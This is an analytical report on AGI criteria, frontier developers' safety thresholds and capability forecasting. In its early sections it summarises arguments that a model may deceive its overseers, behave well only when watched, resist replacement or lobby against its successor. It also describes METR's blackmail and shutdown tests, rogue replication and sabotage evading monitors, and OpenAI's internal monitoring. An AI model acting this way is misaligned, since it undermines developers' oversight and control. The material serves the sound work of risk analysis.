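Which weaknesses matter also depends on the danger. A person who misuses a model can supply the memory, vision and physical action that it lacks. A model acting alone needs substitutes, and developers have already provided some. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how very long inputs and search tools stand in for long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. That criticism is fair when measuring resemblance to a human mind, but a workaround that does the job is as dangerous as the ability itself. The researchers expect the memory workaround to break down over weeks of work, which would limit replication but matter little for a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

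Generality still matters for some dangers. A model that could replicate itself would probably be quite general, because replication requires money, technical skill, deception and planning. Giving expert help with a virus requires much less generality.

### Could a weaker system do the damage?

In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First aka. Deadly pre-Superintelligence*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, yrimon argues that the world may not get as far as superintelligence. The essay starts from Yudkowsky's definition of a "powerful" AGI as one that could invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of human science. yrimon argues that bribing people into starting a nuclear war would take less intelligence than that.

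The argument depends on two qualities, purposefulness and intelligence. Purposefulness is the degree to which separate copies of a model, talking to different people, work towards the same goal. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals. As its intelligence rises, a model becomes able to "get away with murder", meaning it can break its developer's rules without being caught. Training rewards good behaviour that the developer can see. A model might learn from this to behave well always, or only when watched, and yrimon expects the pressure to be competent to favour the latter. Later the model learns to build a stronger successor that keeps its goals, and it can then improve itself until it can take over.

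Between those two points, the model can deceive people, but a stronger AI with different goals would threaten the model as much as it would threaten people. The model might then try something desperate with little chance of success. The essay's mild example is a model that urges all its users to lobby politicians against the release of the next model.

The claim about ability is plausible, since causing a disaster is easier than defeating humanity. A commenter suggests that deepfakes could persuade the crew of a Russian missile silo to fire, but offers no evidence that this would work. People of ordinary intelligence have been able to bribe and deceive since nuclear weapons were invented, and nobody has started a nuclear war that way. An AI could make many more attempts, but a failed one would alert people to the danger. The essay makes a similar point when it calls an open attempt to block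 a successor a "fire alarm".

The claim about motive is weaker. Large-scale desperate acts require copies that share a goal, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect this soon, because developers do not train for it directly. Another commenter doubts that a model would avoid improving itself just because its goals might change. If that is right, there may be no desperate period, but self-improvement could begin sooner, which is also a concern. The essay also calls its milestones "both necessary and sufficient for a dangerous AGI". This would mean that a model that cannot yet build a loyal successor is harmless, which contradicts the essay's title. The argument is consistent only if "dangerous" in that phrase means able to take over, and a model could cause lesser disasters with less capability.

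METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a scenario close to yrimon's. The model was instructed to promote American interests and was about to be replaced by an AI without that goal. The executive who was going to delete it was trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model could cancel the emergency services. It did not do so in any of ten runs, and it also avoided the harmful option in all ten runs of a blackmail scenario and all ten of a leaking scenario. But thirty runs without a harmful action are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and METR thought such models could easily recognize its tests.

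So the case that a model can be dangerous before it is fully general is strongest for misuse, where a person supplies the motive. Morris and colleagues similarly expect the risks from systems below their Expert level to come mostly from people. They place most of the extreme risks, such as a model deceiving its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, at Virtuoso and above. They also note that the order in which a model acquires skills matters, since it may be dangerous if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

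### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What would be observed if a model met it | Who uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI | It matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues | No list of tasks or pass mark |
| AGI Score of 100% | It gets full marks in all ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Cannot register ability above that of a well-educated adult |
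| Cognitive profile | It beats at least half of a sample of adults on all ten faculties | Burnell and colleagues | Good tests of several faculties do not exist |
| Automation of AI research | Researchers work more than ten times as fast as they would without AI | METR | Outsiders depend on the developer for evidence |
| Rogue replication | It obtains money and computers, keeps running and evades shutdown | METR | A safe test can cover only parts of the task |
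| Sabotage of the developer | Internal agents do serious harm in a trial and the monitors miss it | METR | Hard to say which kinds of sabotage to include |
| Decisive biological help | Novices with the model complete steps that novices without it cannot | OpenAI, in its precautions for GPT-5 | Nobody can safely test the whole path to a weapon |
| Decisive help with cyberattacks | It breaks through the defences of a realistic copy of an important network | *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the ability | The same skill helps defenders, so the net effect is unclear |

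## Where do developers set their thresholds, and which have been reached?

Several of these criteria also appear in the safety policies of the three leading developers, who promise to take certain precautions if a model gains the ability in question. Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies change often. Anthropic's ninth version has been in force since July 2026, and Google is on its fourth. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would revise it again.

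### What the policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned models that people rely on heavily for sensitive work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each area, High and Critical. OpenAI tracks a risk this way if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

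Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Area | Developer and level | Ability that triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a catastrophic weapon | Filters on conversations, access controls, rewards for finding ways round the filters, protection of the weights |
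| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Lets a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | The same protections for more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| | OpenAI, High | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
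| | Google, critical | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before release, and security level 2+ |
| Cyber attack | Anthropic | No threshold | |
| | OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As for biology, and probably safeguards on large-scale internal use |
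| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | Not specified in the 2025 text |
| | Google, critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before release, and security level 2+ |
| AI research | Anthropic | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part through automation | Logs of all critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment assessments, externally reviewed reports |
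| | OpenAI, High | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Security controls |
| | Google, acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety case, and security level 3 |
| | Google, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A safety case, and security level 4 |

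A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's security levels follow a five-step scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for protecting model weights. Level 2+ includes defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

Thresholds that look similar can be reached at very different times. A model that is only a very good assistant would reach OpenAI's High level for AI research. Google's acceleration level applies only once AI has sped up progress, while Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", allows the company to act on a forecast.

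Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, not for internal use or further development, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders. When it judges a release, it may also consider what rival models already offer. If another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for any one release, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

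Anthropic worries about the same problem but draws a different conclusion. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are much stricter. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to beat, which would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. For automated research, it recommends controls that could stop a malicious employee, even the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. If a model crosses a threshold, the company can therefore do everything it planned and still fall short of what it believes safety requires.

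### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold several times. According to its log of revisions, in March 2025 it had two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that had no entry-level threshold.

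Under the new text, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated AI research threshold as one of two changes of this kind since the previous report, the other being about novel weapons.

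The policy explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently. The "effective" scale of training then grows 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold increase. As a formula, the acceleration factor is

ln(this year's growth) / ln(growth in a normal year)

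and the test is whether it reaches 2. This is a harder test than it may sound. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and computing power grew as usual, efficiency would rise 9-fold instead of 3-fold and the total would be 27. The factor would be ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5. To reach 2 without extra computing power, algorithmic progress would have to go three times as fast.

Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring would not count.

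METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this an early-warning threshold. A company can cross it while the danger is still low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 2026, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low at that time. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

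Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In March 2025, the higher of its two weapons thresholds covered any model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The threshold now covers models that can substitute for scarce experts, compared with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Anthropic said it made the change to track more closely the danger that concerns it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. A model that made every step much faster except the expert's might never trigger the threshold.

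Both changes are part of a broader retreat from fixed rules. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold, so its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe but does not specify what the argument must contain.

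thezvi expects a leading developer whose model technically crosses a line, but seems harmless, to move the line or find some other way to ignore the event. He expects the reverse as well: if a model is obviously risky and technically under the line, the company will probably act as though it had crossed. He grants that rules must sometimes loosen, or nobody would dare to write strict ones. His complaint is that the bar for changing a rule just as a model reaches it is far too low, because people who are hurrying towards a release will find reasons why this particular crossing shouldn't count.

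In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a threshold two weeks after saying it could barely rule out that the threshold had been crossed, which looks bad. Some of the substance survived, since the old rule would have required Anthropic to analyze the risk from misaligned models, and it already did so for each new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. But the old threshold would have given an earlier warning than the current one. The current policy partly acknowledges this loss by saying that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

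Anthropic does not always move its thresholds out of its models' reach. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about one model.

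### Biology and the "cannot rule out" standard

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under its stricter biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. They consisted of measures against theft of the model's weights and a narrow set of filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

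Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time of the decision, the company had to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold to keep the ordinary safeguards. If the tests were unclear, the stricter safeguards applied. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Three weeks later, it did the same with GPT-5.

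This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *H* the expected harm if it does and nobody adds safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the harm. They are worth having whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be two hundred times as large as the burden of the filters, a half per cent chance of it is enough to justify switching them on. The decision to do so is therefore poor evidence that the model is dangerous, because a developer would make it whether they thought the ability unlikely or nearly certain. People who say that a model "reached" the biological threshold in 2025 usually mean that its developer could no longer rule it out.

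A model meets Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" for its critical levels, which are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported. Because these users were trained, they are closer to the novel-weapons threshold, which concerns a well-funded team that lacks a specialist, than to the novice whom most of the 2025 precautions were meant to stop. The word "could" matters because much legitimate research on disease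 might also help someone make a weapon. The case shows that scientists found Claude useful in work of this kind, but not whether any of them could have made a weapon with it that they couldn't have made without it.

Safeguards that exist in a policy can also be missing in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the company's own August report, which disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months, or about 400,000 exchanges a day. Contractors are a smaller and more traceable group than the public, which limits the damage, but Anthropic had not noticed the lapse. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then took a less favourable view of the risk from non-novel weapons than it had before, but still rated it no higher than "low". When a model has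 a dangerous ability, a low rating depends on safeguards such as these filters.

### Cyber attack: from precaution to demonstration

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber attack in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It again described the step as precautionary, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model had the ability. By the summer OpenAI was using firmer wording, saying it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High.

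Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in spring 2026 after internal assessments found, in the words of Pattaya Mail's *AI could soon build smarter versions of itself, Anthropic warns*, that it could "easily identify and create software vulnerabilities". The model then found thousands of serious flaws for the defenders in Project Glasswing, which leaves little doubt that it can identify them. No written threshold called for the restriction, because Anthropic's policy has none for cyber attacks. thezvi understands the argument that cyber attacks alone are not catastrophic enough to belong on the policy's list of thresholds, but finds the omission odd. The restriction also supports his prediction that a company will hold back an obviously risky model regardless of its rules. It reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but suggests that the list is inadequate.

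On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, its higher level, in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. To reach Critical, a model must be able to attack well-defended systems with no more human help than a broad instruction.

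OpenAI had to work out much of its response as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, noted that the company had not yet said what it would do about Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the rest from the internet and brought in outside testers, including government agencies. It also delayed some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Serious alerts go to staff, who should stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity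 being monitored.

OpenAI nevertheless went on to release models under the Astra name, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The August finding was preliminary and concerned an unfinished model. It shows that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level at that point, but not that the product people use today has reached it. Google's framework requires Gemini 4 to be assessed for critical abilities before its first external release. The framework mentions sharing a worrying result only with government authorities and, possibly, other outside organisations. Google aims to inform governments only if a model at a critical level poses a material risk that safeguards have not dealt with.

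OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the hack of Hugging Face, and that it had rated its previous models High, not Critical. Models below a threshold set for the worst kind of attacker can still be dangerous, particularly when an attack begins inside the developer's own research systems. Until that summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

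### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The tests had produced a working example of the danger itself, which no biology test would be allowed to do.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can take impractically long. A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut to the solution. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, which is a mistake in one program that its maker can correct, a mathematical shortcut threatens every program that relies on the same problem, however carefully written. The remedy is to replace the encryption method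 everywhere.

The companies have not named the affected methods. They say the weaknesses have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They also say the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the American standards agency NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Those standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

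Outsiders can't easily judge how serious this is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. The Rupture Brief (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, notes that two American government notices of 2 December differed. Three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice, while the National Security Agency wrote separately of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both may be true, because someone can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, which matters far more for state secrets than for shopping orders.

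Unlike in the biological cases of 2025, the models demonstrated this ability, although the companies have not disclosed how the work was divided between the models and the researchers. The result also fits the written thresholds poorly. OpenAI's Critical level describes exploits and attacks on hardened systems, and a mathematical shortcut is neither until someone uses it to build an attack. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Google's looser wording, about help that adds expected harm on a severe scale, would probably cover it, but Google was not involved.

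The companies still told the government promptly, consulted it on what to publish, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures can keep the public from using a model's skill, but they can't remove the flaws it has found. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could too.

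## How well can the next model's abilities be predicted?

OpenAI discovered that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities by testing the model after it had been built. An earlier warning would have been more useful, because it gives a developer time to prepare safeguards or decide not to train the model. Before training starts, developers can forecast a new model's error in predicting text very accurately. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder, and most such forecasts just extrapolate from past test results.

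### Training loss is easier to predict than ability

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources its developer spends on training. The one that OpenAI's researchers fitted around the time of GPT-3 is L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. Under this law, every doubling of computation multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.048) = 0.967, a cut of about 3%, and ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 10%. A developer can therefore train a series of small, cheap models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a model that would cost thousands of times as much. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted that model's final loss this way from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

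The curve is smooth largely because loss is an average over many tokens. A model learns many small things in training, some of them quickly, but each affects only a few of those tokens, so a sudden gain in one skill barely changes the average. For the same reason, forecasters can learn little about any particular skill from the loss. Text about exploiting software flaws, for example, is a tiny share of all text, so a model could get much better at predicting it with almost no visible change in the loss.

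OpenAI was able to predict GPT-4's results on part of one programming test from the results of smaller models. Its results were harder to predict on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss also measures the base model before the post-training and tools that now account for much of the gain in ability. Equal falls in loss do not necessarily bring equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not rise and fall in step with it.

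### Measuring tasks in human working time

The most widely used forecasts of ability rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

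*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, timed more than 800 attempts, and averaged the times of the successful ones. It then had AI agents try the same tasks and used software to score their answers.

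The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The fitting program looks for the α and β that make the recorded results most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't dominate the result. When *p* is one half, the left side of the formula is zero, so the time horizon is

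*t* = 2^(α/β)

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, at about 30 minutes. Those figures imply a curve with α of about 4.18 and β of about 0.57, on which the model completes 91% of ten-minute tasks and 29% of eight-hour ones. Because the curve slopes gently, a model will fail at many tasks well below its horizon and succeed at some well above it. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

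Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, which means that the horizon was doubling at regular intervals, about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The rate depends a good deal on which tasks and which years go into the fit:

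| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | 7 months | 1.8-fold |
| From 2023 | Original 170 | 5.4 months | 2.2-fold |
| From 2023 | Revised 228 | 4.3 months | 2.6-fold |
| From 2024 | Original 170 | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold |
| From 2024 | Revised 228 | 2.9 months | 4.2-fold |

The models stayed the same between the second row and the third, but the new tasks changed their estimates. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper.

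Individual models' time horizons are less certain than the trend. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the reanalysis could not test for.

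The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might take someone who knows the project an hour or two.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number. Its Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a formula much like METR's:

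score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI fits all the values of *C*, *D* and *a* together, using a large table of models and benchmarks. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

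The scale is arbitrary, like the IQ scale. GPT-5 has a score of 150, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that pace, a record-setting model released fifteen months after GPT-5 would score about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 came out at that point and scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it.

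A model can score highly and still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Is there a unit of ability?

The index rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upwards. People cite the first to argue that progress is steady and the second to argue that it is explosive. Lewis thinks the two graphs are essentially the same, with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that neither measures capability.

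Measuring how fast something is changing requires a scale with equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius, for example, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. For an AI test to meet that standard, its score must be proportional to whatever the test measures, which must in turn be proportional to the ability people care about. Lewis gives the example of football. Running speed is measured in equal steps and good players tend to be fast, but nobody would say that a player who runs 10% faster is 10% better.

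Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, about twelve. If each extra hour represents the same amount of ability, that one step was bigger than all earlier progress in AI. If each doubling does, it was a little more than one ordinary step. The data can't determine which reading is right. Epoch AI's index has the same problem, because its even spacing comes from the shape of the curve Epoch chose. Benchmarks also change as models improve, because their designers aim for a difficulty that separates the best current systems. A change in the tests can therefore look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

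Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate how difficult each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, and compared that with the time people needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between two minutes and half an hour, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest task in the set takes people 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern should continue beyond that.

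Lewis's argument is convincing against statements such as "the next model will be twice as capable", and it weakens claims that progress in general is speeding up. It is less of a problem for predictions about particular tasks. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, and a forecaster doesn't need a unit of ability to predict that a model will complete half of a given set of forty-hour programming tasks. The developers' thresholds also concern particular abilities, so predicting whether a model will cross one doesn't require a general scale, although none of the thresholds is stated in hours of programming.

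### METR's projection of November 2025

In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used the time horizon to judge near-future models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called this evaluation a big step forward. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and thought that further development of similar models was very unlikely to lead to automated AI research or rogue replication unless the trend broke dramatically.

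Three months later, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR worked out an upper limit for what OpenAI might reach in the following six months. The calculation had four steps:

1. METR measured the model's horizon. The best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It drew many random samples from its own data, a method called bootstrapping, and redid the analysis on each. Every sample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
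3. It extended each sample forward at that sample's growth rate, but started the clock 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in internal use by then.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one sample in forty exceeded.

The worst case for April 2026 was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, which was a cautious figure. April was about five months after the model's release, and the allowance for unreleased models added two more. By a rough calculation, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow over those seven months to 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or to about 9 hours if it doubled every four. The rest of the worst-case figure came from using an extreme sample instead of a typical one.

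METR thought most reasonable variations on this method would give a figure below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for either danger. An agent at that level would fail at least half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the day-long tasks. METR had also found that agents did worse in real settings than on benchmarks, and that AI had given experienced programmers little or no benefit in a trial in early 2025. It concluded that, if the trend held, the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low.

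The conclusion rested on arithmetic and on OpenAI's assurance to METR that it knew of no unshared technique or internal tool that would greatly improve the model's performance. METR did not check this independently. The evidence from the programming trial soon became outdated. By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) described new data suggesting that more recent models did speed developers up, probably by more than the raw figures showed.

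### What had happened by April 2026

OpenAI's models appear to have stayed within the limit. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* gives GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a horizon of 394 minutes (about six and a half hours), which is half the worst case. METR measured it after the change of tasks that had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so the original tasks might well have given a lower figure. However, the limit was set for April, so staying within it in December is only a mild test.

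Including other developers changes the comparison. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, already above the worst case forecast for April. METR then corrected a modelling error, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval was too wide for METR to say whether the best public model had passed the 20-hour ceiling. METR's task set was also nearly saturated by then. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably (Cotra, 2026).

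METR's projection covered only OpenAI, so Anthropic's model did not disprove it. But if the projection had been used as a limit on the next model from any leading company, Anthropic's model would have almost reached that limit in less than three months. A limit for the whole industry has to start from the best model anywhere and allow for the fastest-growing developer.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. With ten months of fast progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

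### When trends break

These projections all assume that the trend continues. A trend break is a jump in ability well above what past progress would predict, and there has been at least one since GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the index and the time horizon, the best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

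The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check.

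Reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI published this analysis in April 2026. Forecasters who relied on the old trend line between those dates would have underestimated progress. Forecasters who expect a break from the trend can also be wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good reasons to think that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that.

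Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. In November, METR reported the same rate, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown had not yet happened, but the prediction also covers 2027.

AI could also break the trend by speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If this acceleration continues, forecasts based on past growth rates will be too low.

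### The November 2026 update and the next six months

The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

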